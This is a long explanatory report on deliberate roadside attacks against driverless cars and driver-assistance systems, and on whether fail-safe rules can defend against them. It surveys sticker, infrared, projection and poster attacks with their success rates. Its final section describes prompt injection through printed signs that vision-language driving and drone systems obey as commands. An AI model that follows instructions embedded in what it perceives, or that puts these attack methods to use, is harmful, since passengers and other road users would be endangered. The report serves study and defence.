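# Deliberate attacks on autonomous vehicles through roadside objects and infrastructure, and whether fail-safe rules can defend against them

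## How a driverless car reads the road and what an outsider can change

A driverless car steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. Its computers choose a path using a detailed map and data from cameras and other sensors. Because these decisions depend on what is beside the road, someone may be able to mislead the car without breaking into its software, by altering a sign, projecting a picture, leaving a box at the kerb or tampering with a traffic light. A roadside attack is a deliberate change to the road's surroundings, made by someone without access to the car's software and intended to cause a wrong driving decision.

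One obvious defence is a fixed rule that the car slows down or stops when something looks wrong. A car that stops at every doubtful sign is hard to crash, but it is also easy to strand, and some attackers want it to stop.

### From the sensors to the brakes

A robotaxi, a driverless car that carries paying passengers, can use three kinds of sensor to read a junction with traffic lights. Cameras capture colour and lettering, so the car depends on them to tell a red light from a green one. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to map the shape and distance of nearby objects as a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar does something similar with radio waves. Its picture is coarser, but it measures speed well and keeps working in fog and heavy rain. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several cities, fits all three to its newest cars, along with microphones that pick up sirens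 (Waymo, 2026).

The next step is perception, which turns sensor data into a list of objects, signs, lanes and signals. It relies on neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training on many examples instead of from hand-written instructions. For each camera picture, a network typically outputs a set of boxes, each with a label ("pedestrian", "stop sign") and a confidence score. The system then merges the data from different sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", security researchers' term for a survey), describe two ways of doing this. Early fusion combines the raw data before detecting objects. Late fusion detects objects separately for each sensor, then pairs up boxes that overlap by more than a set amount. Either way, data from one sensor can help reveal another's mistake. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a camera that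 detects a stop sign when lidar data help to show that it is a reflection in a shop window or an advert on the back of a bus. Finally, a tracker links the boxes from one picture to the next, so that a cyclist who briefly disappears behind a van stays on the list.

Meanwhile the system works out where the car is, often to within centimetres, by matching live sensor data against the map. Waymo (2020) builds that map by first having staff drive every street in cars with sensors. The map stores lane lines, speed limits, stop signs, crosswalks and the positions of traffic lights, so the software has the location of the lights at our junction before any camera detects them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input alongside the sensors, with detours and temporary stop signs left to live perception. The map can therefore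 help the car when an attacker hides a mapped stop sign, but it is least useful against a false temporary sign.

Other software predicts where the cyclist and the oncoming cars will go. The planner then uses the perception output to decide whether to go, stop, turn or change lane. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) splits this work into three layers. Route planning picks the streets, behavioural planning decides whether to enter the junction now or wait, and local planning draws the exact path. Control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Each stage uses the previous stage's output without checking it, so a mistake at the camera can affect the braking.

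Commercial systems blur these stages more than they used to. In 2022 *SoK*, a survey of security research on autonomous driving by Shen, Wang and colleagues, described "end-to-end" designs, in which a single network turns sensor data into driving commands, as suitable only for demonstrations. By August 2026 Waymo's competitors were increasingly relying on them, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's own system falls between a staged design and an end-to-end one. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a large learned model proposes the car's path but still produces an explicit list of objects and road features, and a separate onboard layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo calls this layer a "hard backstop" but also "AI-based", so it is not simply a short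 list of fixed rules.

Much of the research concerns driver assistance rather than driverless cars. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). Tesla's Autopilot and the open-source openpilot are Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human watches the road and must be ready to take over. A robotaxi is Level 4, meaning that it needs nobody in the driver's seat but works only under limited conditions. Researchers can buy a Tesla, whereas a vehicle fit for full driverless experiments costs about $250,000, according to Shen and colleagues. These studies mostly run driverless software, such as Baidu's Apollo, in a simulator.

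Attack tests on Autopilot can overstate or understate the risk to robotaxis. Autopilot uses cameras as its core sensor, so a trick that works on it may fail against a robotaxi with lidar and a detailed map. But when a Level 2 car brakes for no reason, the supervising human can press the accelerator, whereas an empty robotaxi needs a remote operator or a recovery crew to get it moving again.

### What an outsider can touch and know

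Security researchers call a description of an attacker's goal, capability and knowledge a threat model. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) separates "outside" attackers, who can change only the car's environment or interfere with its sensors, from "inside" attackers, who plant malware in the car or corrupt the data used to train it. It rates outside attacks as the easiest to mount. A roadside attacker is an outsider who can mark a sign or the road surface, place an object, shine light on a wall or road, or interfere with public equipment such as traffic lights. Beaming false signals into a lidar or radar unit also requires no access to the car's software, but it takes more specialised equipment and skill, and it tampers with the sensor rather than the street.

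Many published attacks are less realistic because they require detailed knowledge of the targeted network. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's complete design, including the numbers learned in training. In a black-box attack the attacker has none of this information, and grey-box attacks lie between. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues catalogued were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box. No robotaxi company publishes its networks. An attacker can build the attack against a similar open-source network and hope that it also works on the target, as Chi, Msahli and colleagues assume in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, but the success rate may be lower. Keeping the network secret does not protect against someone with a cardboard box, because using one requires no knowledge of the network.

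A crash attack is meant to make the car drive when or where it should not, such as through a red light. A halt attack is meant to make it stop or refuse to proceed unnecessarily. Researchers call this denial of service, by analogy with flooding a website until it stops responding. Halts are usually less harmful to the passenger than crashes, but a stationary car can block a fire station. Wan and colleagues point to possible political and financial motives for halt attacks, including sabotage by a rival company. They also suspect that commercial planning software is designed to favour caution, because a single fatal crash can ruin a business. If they are right, halt attacks reinforce a tendency the car already has.

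Whichever goal the attacker has, the driving goes wrong through one of four errors:

- **A missed object.** A pedestrian stands on the crossing and perception does not report one.
- **An invented object.** Perception reports a pedestrian where there is only a picture of one.
- **A misread object.** Perception reports a real object with the wrong meaning or position. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, recount an experiment in which reflected sunlight turned a 30 km/h sign into an 80 for the software.
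- **Excessive caution about an object seen correctly.** Perception reports a box beside the road, which is true, and the planner stops anyway.

The first three follow the hiding, appearing and misclassifying attacks in the survey by Khan and colleagues. The fourth comes from Wan and colleagues, who used boxes and parked bicycles entirely off the road to make open-source driverless software stop permanently in simulation. Waymo cars have had similar trouble with traffic cones outside simulation. A box in the lane is different because a car should stop for it.

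Attacks meant to cause a crash mostly rely on the car missing an object, while attacks meant to halt it mostly rely on the car detecting an object that isn't there or being too cautious. Making the car misread a traffic light can do either, depending on which colour it mistakes for which. An attack that halts a car can also cause a crash, because a car that brakes hard for a nonexistent pedestrian on a motorway exit may well be hit from behind.

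### Adversarial examples

Many attacks on perception use an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately altered to make a neural network misclassify it, often so slightly that a person would not notice or care. A network that recognises stop signs uses millions of numbers, rather than a definition of a stop sign, to turn a grid of pixels into a score for each label. An attacker who knows those numbers can calculate which small changes to the pixels lower the "stop sign" score fastest, make those changes, and repeat until another label scores higher. The result may look to a human like an ordinary sign with some dirt on it.

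Doing this to an image file is much easier than doing it to a street. An attacker on the street controls only the object, not the pixels. Printing shifts the object's colours, the sun moves, and the car's viewing angle changes as it approaches. Researchers therefore look for alterations that still work across many simulated angles and lighting conditions, which usually makes them larger and more visible. Even so, Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 studies they reviewed.

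Many roadside attacks use ordinary pictures or objects rather than adversarial examples. A projected picture of a pedestrian may fool a camera for the same reason it would briefly fool a person. Training a network to resist small, finely calculated changes does nothing to defend against a convincing picture or a real traffic cone.

### Why a fooled component may not change the driving

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack had its intended effect, so interpreting it requires knowing what that effect was. Usually the effect is on one component. For example, the rate might be the percentage of camera frames in which the object detector missed a stop sign. That doesn't show whether the car then ran the sign, and Shen and colleagues found that few researchers had tested this. Of the 63 attacks and defences in their tables, only 16 (25.4%) came with any test of how the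 whole system drove. For camera object detection, the most popular target, the share was 7.4%. In a comparable survey of attacks on drones, it was 100%.

A car can still brake correctly after its detector makes an error. A detector that misses a stop sign 60 metres away has time to find it at 40, and if it misses the sign only in the last few metres, the planner has already decided to stop. Another sensor or the map may supply what the camera missed. The tracker also keeps a sign in memory through short gaps in detection. Suppose that an attack hides a sign in 70% of frames and that the tracker drops a sign only after 20 misses in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance that any given 20 frames were all misses would be 0.7²⁰, which is less than one in a thousand. The true chance is higher because misses cluster at the distances that suit the attack, but a high success rate per frame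 can still have little effect on how the car drives. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that even a 98% success rate against the detector may not be enough to disturb tracking.

The researchers also tested this by running three well-known attacks on stop signs through a complete simulated driving system at speeds from 10 to 30 mph. All three were very effective at fooling the detector at close range, but two never made the car run the stop sign, and the third did so only at 10 mph. For one of the attacks, the researchers compared the simulated detections with 20 real drives and found an average correlation of 0.75. This is decent support for the detection results, but the comparison did not test the whole car on the road.

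The early attacks failed partly because nobody had designed them with the rest of the car in mind, so their failure offers little reassurance. When Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) accounted for braking distance and tracking in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the rate of stop-sign violations in simulation rose by around 70%. A car can also behave wrongly when its detector makes no mistakes. In the attacks with boxes and bicycles, the car stood still in an empty road even though every detection was correct, so a test of the detector alone would have missed the failure.

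### The vocabulary of stopping safely

Five terms from safety engineering recur in the debate over defences. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions that engineers designed the system to handle. If a driverless taxi service runs in rain but shuts down for snow, snow is outside its domain.

A known road segment is a stretch of road whose lanes, signs, signals and speed limits are in the car's map before it drives there. It is similar to the street you take to work every day, where you would notice at once if the stop sign were missing.

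The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state a car must reach when it cannot continue its trip safely. A driver with a failing engine reaches it by rolling onto the hard shoulder and switching on the hazard lights. A robotaxi must do this unaided, so Waymo runs a second computer in the background to bring the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Where the car stops matters a great deal, because a stopped car that would be harmless in a parking bay is dangerous just past a bend.

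A fail-safe rule is a fixed rule that replaces the normal driving decision with a more cautious one when a stated condition holds. Lift doors follow a similar rule when they reopen because something has broken the light beam between them. This keeps the doors from closing on people's fingers, but it also lets anyone hold the lift by putting an arm in the way.

A hard-fail rule is the strictest kind of fail-safe rule. It makes the car stop or avoid the road and leaves the driving system no discretion. Under a hard-fail rule against closed roads, a car turns away from every "road closed" sign, including one that a prankster has moved from a building site.

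## Altered traffic signs and cars that remember them

### Stickers on a stop sign

Stop signs and speed limit signs are the most common targets in research on roadside attacks. These signs are unguarded, and a car that misses a stop sign may drive into crossing traffic. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes stickers that looked like graffiti but led a neural network to read a real stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

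The researchers photographed the sign from many positions and in different light, and added artificial changes in brightness and cropping, so that the pattern would keep working as a car approached. Their program overlaid a trial pattern on every photograph, scaled and tilted to match the sign, and measured how far the network's output was, on average, from "speed limit 45". It then adjusted the pattern to reduce that average and repeated the process. A pattern that worked only from straight ahead scored badly because it failed in most of the photographs. The program also penalised large changes and colours that a printer could not reproduce.

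In still photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres), the best sticker design made the network misread the sign as a speed limit every time, and a version that imitated lettering worked in two thirds. The researchers then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph, and the best design succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. A second network misread a sign with a similar design in 87.5% of frames.

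The team had trained both networks itself, and the attack used full knowledge of them. No car acted on their readings. The networks were classifiers, which name the object in a picture already cropped around it, and the researchers cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the share of pictures read as the speed limit the attack was meant to produce fell to 70% for one network and 60% for the other, although both still misread the sign at least 90% of the time.

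A car needs a detector, which must find a sign in a whole street scene before identifying it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised the altered signs. The sticker team, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, responded with patterns designed for detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), they hid a stop sign from YOLO in 85% of video frames in a laboratory and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign, also designed against YOLO, hid it from Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of laboratory frames but only 40.2% of outdoor ones. These results showed that detectors could be fooled, although the first stickers had not fooled them. The team left tests on moving vehicles to later work.

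*Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), from the security company McAfee, describes tests on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera system. The researchers began with four stickers designed to fool a webcam, but eventually needed only one small piece of tape to make the car display a 35 mph limit as 85. When the driver double-tapped a lever, an early version of Tesla's cruise control adopted the displayed limit, and the car began to accelerate. The testers braked well before it reached 85, so MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) overstated the result. Mobileye replied that the altered sign could have fooled a person too, and that autonomous cars would also use mapping and other data. The tape did not fool a newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 vehicle, although McAfee described that testing as very limited.

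### Thirty tests on production cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2025, describes a much broader test. The researchers tried three published attacks on four production cars from a list of five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they used or which result belonged to which car.

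Of the four cars, one read only stop signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The researchers tested three attacks meant to hide the sign: the 2018 stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 method by Zhao and colleagues and a 2022 method by Jia and colleagues. They could not inspect the cars' networks, so they built each attack against each of two public detectors and checked whether it also worked on the cars. They ran each of the 30 combinations of pairing, attack and detector three times.

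The tests took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed unaltered signs correctly.

The attack failed in every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in every run in the other two. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the car that read both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% against networks that the attacks had not been designed for. The reported rates also poorly predicted which attacks would work on the cars. Jia and colleagues had reported the highest rate, 89.8%, but their attack failed on every car, while the 2018 stickers, with the lowest reported rate of 18.9%, produced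 one of the two successes.

The gap probably isn't due to poor copies of the attacks. None of the three teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the networks they were designed for, the rebuilt attacks came within three percentage points of the published rates or beat them.

How far the result extends to other cars is less clear. The researchers estimate that it applies to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, while the team tested only one model from each of four. The tests also measured only what the cars displayed to a human driver, so they give no direct evidence about how a robotaxi would drive.

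### A memory tied to a place

While investigating why the attacks failed, the researchers found that some of the cars remembered signs. They showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, either displaying a speed limit when they reached the spot or keeping a stop sign on the screen until they had passed it.

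Wang and colleagues use the term "spatial memorization" for a car's storing a sign's type and location until it has passed that location, however long this takes. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. The longer memory is useful in normal driving because a sign still applies after a lorry has blocked the camera's view of it.

A car that remembers signs needs only one clear reading to store a sign. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent every clear reading as the car approaches, whereas a false sign has to be read successfully only once.

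Memory cannot fully explain the 28 failures. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own networks probably account for some of the failures. Stored maps do not explain them, because no map would have contained signs that stood briefly on a car-park roof. The researchers call memory "one potential major factor", which is the strongest claim their evidence supports.

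### How memory changes the odds

Earlier papers usually averaged an attack's success over all camera frames. Suppose an attack always fails in the far half of the approach and always succeeds in the near half, for an average of 50%. A car with memory detects a real sign in the far half and stores it, so an attack meant to hide that sign never works. An attack meant to create a false sign always works, because the car stores the false sign in the near half.

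Wang and colleagues express this as a formula. Let *d* be the distance from which the car can read a normal sign, *v* the car's speed, and *t* the time for which it must see a sign in order to store it. The approach then contains *m* = *d*/(*vt*) windows, each just long enough to store a sign. If the attack succeeds at a constant rate *f* along the approach, then:

- the chance of hiding a real sign is *f*^*m*, because the attack must succeed in every window;
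- the chance of planting a false sign is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*m*, because the attack must succeed in at least one.

The study's full metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, allow the success rate to change with distance by dividing the approach into *n* stretches, each with its own rate. SysHA is the product of these rates, each raised to the power *m*/*n*. SysAA is one minus the same product calculated with failure rates.

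With five windows and a 50% success rate in each, an attack that hides a sign has a 3.1% chance of succeeding overall, while one that plants a false sign has a 96.9% chance. To succeed nine times out of ten, an attacker would need a rate of about 98% in each window to hide a sign, but only about 37% to plant a false one.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against academic networks, using a stop sign. They calculated the effect of memory for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

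| Hiding attack | Success per frame, network it was designed for | With memory | Success per frame, six other networks | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Zhao and colleagues had also designed a false-sign attack. It was only about a third as successful as their hiding attack when judged by single frames on the network it was designed for. With memory included, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for hiding. On the six other networks, the rates were 64.2% for the false sign and 12.4% for hiding.

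These are estimates from a model that multiplies the windows' rates as if they were independent, although an attack that fails in one window is likely to fail in the next. The attack's success also depends on the car's speed. If a car can read a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it, and an attack hides the sign 90% of the time in each window, then at 5 mph the car has about 22 windows and the attack succeeds about 9% of the time. At 30 mph the car has fewer than four windows, and the attack succeeds about 68% of the time. The slow car-park tests may therefore have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a street.

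Under SysHA, a stop sign also counts as seen if the car reads it at any point before passing it, even too late to stop. At 30 mph, hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 13 metres. On the network they were designed for, the 2018 stickers hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres and in 65.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, but in only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. If each five-metre stretch is one window, the stickers have about a 65% chance of hiding the sign until the car is 15 metres away, but less than a 1% chance of hiding it along the whole approach. A car that reads the sign too late to stop would show it on the driver's screen but still run it.

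Even with these corrections, a car that remembers signs is easier to fool by planting a false sign than by hiding a real one. Hiding a stop sign is a crash attack, while planting one is usually a halt attack, so a memory that helps the car obey real signs also makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car needlessly. A manufacturer could require more evidence before the car stores a sign. If a sign had to appear in three of five windows, an attack that works in 50% of windows would succeed half the time overall, whether it was hiding a sign or planting one. Planting would be harder than under the one-reading rule, but hiding would be much easier.

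An attack that makes a car read one sign as another, as McAfee's tape did, has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading of a speed limit, and close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. Wang and colleagues did not test which design the cars use.

### False signs that look like street art

Later tests on two other production systems fit the prediction that false signs are easier. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used a text-to-image ("T2I") generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that sign-reading software identifies as traffic signs. An attacker needs no access to a real sign and could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook the pictures for real signs.

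The researchers drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of passes, the cars' screens showed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" warning. The researchers cleared the cars' memory between passes so that a false sign from one pass could not carry over to the next.

They also filmed the pictures outdoors from up to 30 metres, with a camera set up like those in Baidu's Apollo driving system. The pictures worked in 83.3% of frames overall. The false speed limit worked in more than 96% of frames in sunshine, under cloud and at night. The false stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but 47.8% at night. Even at the night-time rate, with five memory windows, the car has a 96% chance of storing the sign.

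The production cars only displayed the false signs. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator, where the car stopped unnecessarily in all ten runs. Earlier false-sign attacks caused no stops in the simulator because the detector recognised the signs only at short range, too late to affect the car's decision.

### Edge patches and a defence against stickers

Other researchers have recently tried to make altered signs look more normal to people. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confined their patches to a thin band around the sign's edge, leaving its symbol or number clear. In tests on digital images, where the attacker had full knowledge of the network, the patches' highest success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%.

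The physical test was much more limited. The researchers printed the altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and cropped the pictures before classification. The patches fooled the network they were designed for in 78.3% of photographs and three others in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate fell with distance, and because the prints were small, 1.5 metres is equivalent to only about five metres from a full-size sign. The test included no detector, video or vehicle, so there is little reason yet to expect these patches to change how a car drives.

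Some evidence suggests that better training can help against stickers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a training method called LAMDA by applying the sticker technique of Eykholt and colleagues to a real 35 mph sign. Four networks with ordinary training, each given photographs from four distances, read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. With LAMDA, they read it correctly in 12. However, the longest distance was under five metres, and the stickers had been designed to fool other networks. An attacker who designed them to fool the defended network might succeed more often.

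### Light that people cannot see

People cannot see near-infrared light, but many camera sensors record it as red, purple or magenta. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, placed an infrared display in front of real signs and tested 12 classifiers and detectors from up to 20 metres away. With the display off, the networks read nearly all the signs correctly. An attacker could switch it on by remote control when a chosen car approached.

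At ten metres or more, the light made most of the networks misread a stop sign in most of the tests. At five metres most of them read it correctly again, but that would be too late for a car travelling at 30 mph to stop. The two networks studied most closely often misread the stop sign as a "no vehicles" sign, which could halt a car that has a hard-fail rule against entering closed roads.

*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) covers attacks in which the attacker tries to choose how a car misreads a sign. Its scenarios include making the car read other speed limits as the lowest one, so that it brakes, and making it read a stop sign as a speed limit, so that it drives through.

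For a moving test, Kühr and colleagues put their camera in a real car and drove towards a 30 km/h sign in an indoor car park at no more than 10 km/h. Seven networks then analysed the recorded video from five runs and misread between 23% and 98% of frames, depending on the network and run. The researchers did not test the car's own sign-reading system or any commercial system.

The attack fails in bright daylight, when the camera's exposure is too short to capture the display properly, and it needs a camera without an infrared filter. When the researchers fitted a filter to the same camera, the networks they checked went from misreading every image to reading every image correctly. A filter is a much stronger defence than retraining because it removes the false signal before it reaches any network. But fitting filters to cars already on the road may be impractical, and a camera designed for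 night driving may need the light that the filter blocks.

Kühr and colleagues also wrote software that looks for the unusual colours infrared light leaves in an image. It raised two false alarms in about 27,000 normal images and caught between 55% and 99% of the attacked ones, depending on the test. The car would still need a rule for what to do after an alarm. If it were programmed to stop, an attacker could use the same light to halt it.

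## Projected images, billboards and written commands

A projector or video screen can show a car a sign or pedestrian made only of light and remove it a moment later, whereas an infrared display distorts a real sign. In *MobilBye* (2019), an early demonstration, researchers used a drone-mounted projector to make a Mobileye driver-assistance unit in a moving car accept projected traffic signs as real.

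### Phantoms on the road and on a screen

The best-known experiments come from Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues use "phantom" to mean a flat picture that a driving system mistakes for a real object. They tested two generations of the Tesla Model X's Autopilot computer and the Mobileye 630, a unit that warns a human driver.

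On a closed road, researchers projected a picture of a pedestrian in front of a Tesla travelling at 18 mph on cruise control, and the car braked to 14 mph. They then tested how briefly a stop sign could appear and still be detected, showing it to a Tesla for between one video frame and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 0.42 seconds. The Mobileye unit needed only an eighth of a second, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier in *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020).

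Finally, the researchers hid a stop sign in an advert for half a second and played the advert on a television, which stood in for a hacked digital billboard. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. The television was also in the road, so the test doesn't show that a screen at a normal billboard's distance would work. The project's web page also gives an eighth of a second for this test, but the published account gives half a second.

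Neither company accepted that it had a security flaw. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye replied that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that "this is good enough". Tesla declined to comment because some of the tests used a stop-sign feature that was still experimental.

The Tesla also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which cannot detect a picture of a pedestrian. Nassi and colleagues suspect that it braked anyway because of a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car brakes even if only the camera detects an obstacle. If they are right, the attack worked because of a fail-safe rule. Requiring two types of sensor to detect an obstacle before braking would prevent the car from braking for a projected pedestrian, but it might then hit a real one that only the camera had detected. This rule would also be of little use for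 signs, because only the camera can read them.

Another simple rule would be to ignore anything that appears only briefly. But if the object is real, every half-second of waiting at 30 mph uses up nearly seven metres of stopping distance. An attacker can also get around the rule by displaying the image for longer. Flashing it briefly mainly helps to hide it from a human driver, so an attacker has little reason to do so with a robotaxi, which has no driver.

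These were tests of driver assistance, but a printed stop sign has also halted robotaxis. In Arizona in 2024, Jason Carr stood near the edge of a road in a stop-sign T-shirt. CarExpert's *How a t-shirt stopped this autonomous car in its tracks* reports that several Waymo cars stopped, then drove on when he walked away or hid the shirt. Some viewers thought the cars were stopping for a pedestrian, so Carr tried again from the footpath. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents, treats the sign as the cause.

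Carr's videos suggest that lidar and a detailed map are not enough to rule out a false sign, though they were not a controlled experiment and don't give a success rate. Lidar would have confirmed that something solid was there, because Carr was wearing the sign. The map would have shown no stop sign at that spot, but a car that obeyed only mapped signs would drive past a temporary one at roadworks.

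### Checking whether a sign is real

Nassi and colleagues also proposed a check called GhostBusters, which needs only the camera. When the detector reports a sign, four small neural networks each examine a different property:

- **Context.** One network looks at the surroundings with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A sign on a post is plausible, but one in the sky is not.
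- **Surface.** Another looks for textures that a sign shouldn't have, such as the bricks or leaves behind a projection.
- **Reflected light.** A third looks at brightness, because a projected sign usually gives off more light than a painted one reflects.
- **Depth.** The last looks at how parts of the picture shift between frames as the car moves. Near objects shift more than distant ones, whereas everything on a flat projection shifts together.

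Another network combines the four results and decides whether the sign is real. The researchers trained the system on signs filmed from a car at night and on phantoms projected onto nine surfaces. At a threshold that rejected no real signs in the test, the system caught 99.4% of the phantoms, compared with 97.6% for a single network. It takes about a millisecond per sign, which is fast enough for use in a car.

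The test produced no false alarms, but its 5,108 images, which included the phantoms, were too few to rule out a rate that would matter on the road. Even if all of them had been real signs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in 1,700 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a fleet that passed a million real signs a day would dismiss nearly 600 of them, and each dismissed stop sign could lead to a crash. On a known road segment, a car could reduce this risk by using the check only on signs missing from its map.

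GhostBusters also works better against some images than others. Real signs are flat, so the depth network is more useful against a projected pedestrian than against a projected sign. A printed advert reflects light normally and the surface behind it doesn't show through, so the system has to rely mostly on context.

### Adverts and posters

Printed adverts can also contain phantoms. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing firm's network and hides a road sign in an advert before it is printed. The attacker doesn't have to visit the road, and neither the printers nor passing drivers are likely to notice the sign.

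More recent work uses computed patterns instead of hidden signs. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put such patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards. They tested three research systems built on vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in pictures and text and answer in text. In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approached a pedestrian on a crossing, and the pattern was meant to make the model recommend driving on.

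A pattern designed for one model kept between 73% and 91% of its effectiveness against another, so an attacker might not need to know which model a car uses. The transferred patterns affected the models in 65% to 79% of frames, too often for a tracker to filter out as a brief error. But all three systems are open-source and relied on one simulated camera, and attacks that transfer well between research networks may not transfer to products. The sticker attacks on production cars succeeded far less often than published results on academic networks suggested.

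A poster lying on the road can also make a car detect an obstacle that isn't there. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented posters that look like ordinary road surface to people. In digital tests on six detectors that estimate objects' three-dimensional positions from camera images alone, the posters made the detectors report a nonexistent vehicle in 37% to 63% of attempts. Even an ordinary photograph of a vehicle, laid flat, did so in 6% to 45% of attempts.

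A printed poster succeeded in 49% of images in sunlight, 28% in shade and 20% indoors. The researchers had trained the detector themselves, and no car acted on its output. The posters work only within about ten metres, which a car at 30 mph covers in three quarters of a second. In that time, the planner might brake hard, or the tracker might discard the detected vehicle as noise.

Retraining helps most against a poster that the defender has already seen. An earlier, more conspicuous design fooled two of the detectors in more than 80% of attempts before the researchers retrained them on it and in fewer than 2% afterwards. The posters that resemble road surface still worked in about 20% of attempts after similar retraining, because an attacker can generate many different ones. Lidar would be a more general defence, since a poster has no height.

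### Signs that give orders

The attacks described so far make the car misperceive what is in front of it. A car that uses a vision-language model can also be attacked with a sign it reads correctly, because it may obey what the sign says.

Such a model converts a camera picture into lists of numbers in the same form that it uses for words. It processes the picture together with the developer's written question, such as "What action should the vehicle take?", and generates an answer. Nothing in this process reliably marks the question as an instruction and the lettering on a sign as part of the scene. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) describes the general weakness as a failure to reliably distinguish data from instructions. Attackers already exploit it by hiding commands in web pages and documents that chatbots read, a technique called prompt injection. The confusion is harder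 to avoid on the road because many signs really are instructions.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this with printed signs in *CHAI*, short for "Command Hijacking against embodied AI", where "embodied" means controlling a machine in the physical world. The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, used a language model to suggest short phrases and another program to refine the sign's appearance. They kept what worked on one set of pictures, then tested it on new pictures. They did not need to know the target model's internal design, but they assumed the attacker knew the developer's written prompt.

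The attacks targeted three systems. DriveLM is a research driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera views and then asks it for an action. CloudTrack uses a drone to search for a vehicle that matches a description. The third system picks a roof for a drone's emergency landing. Each ran on either GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, or InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model that anyone can download.

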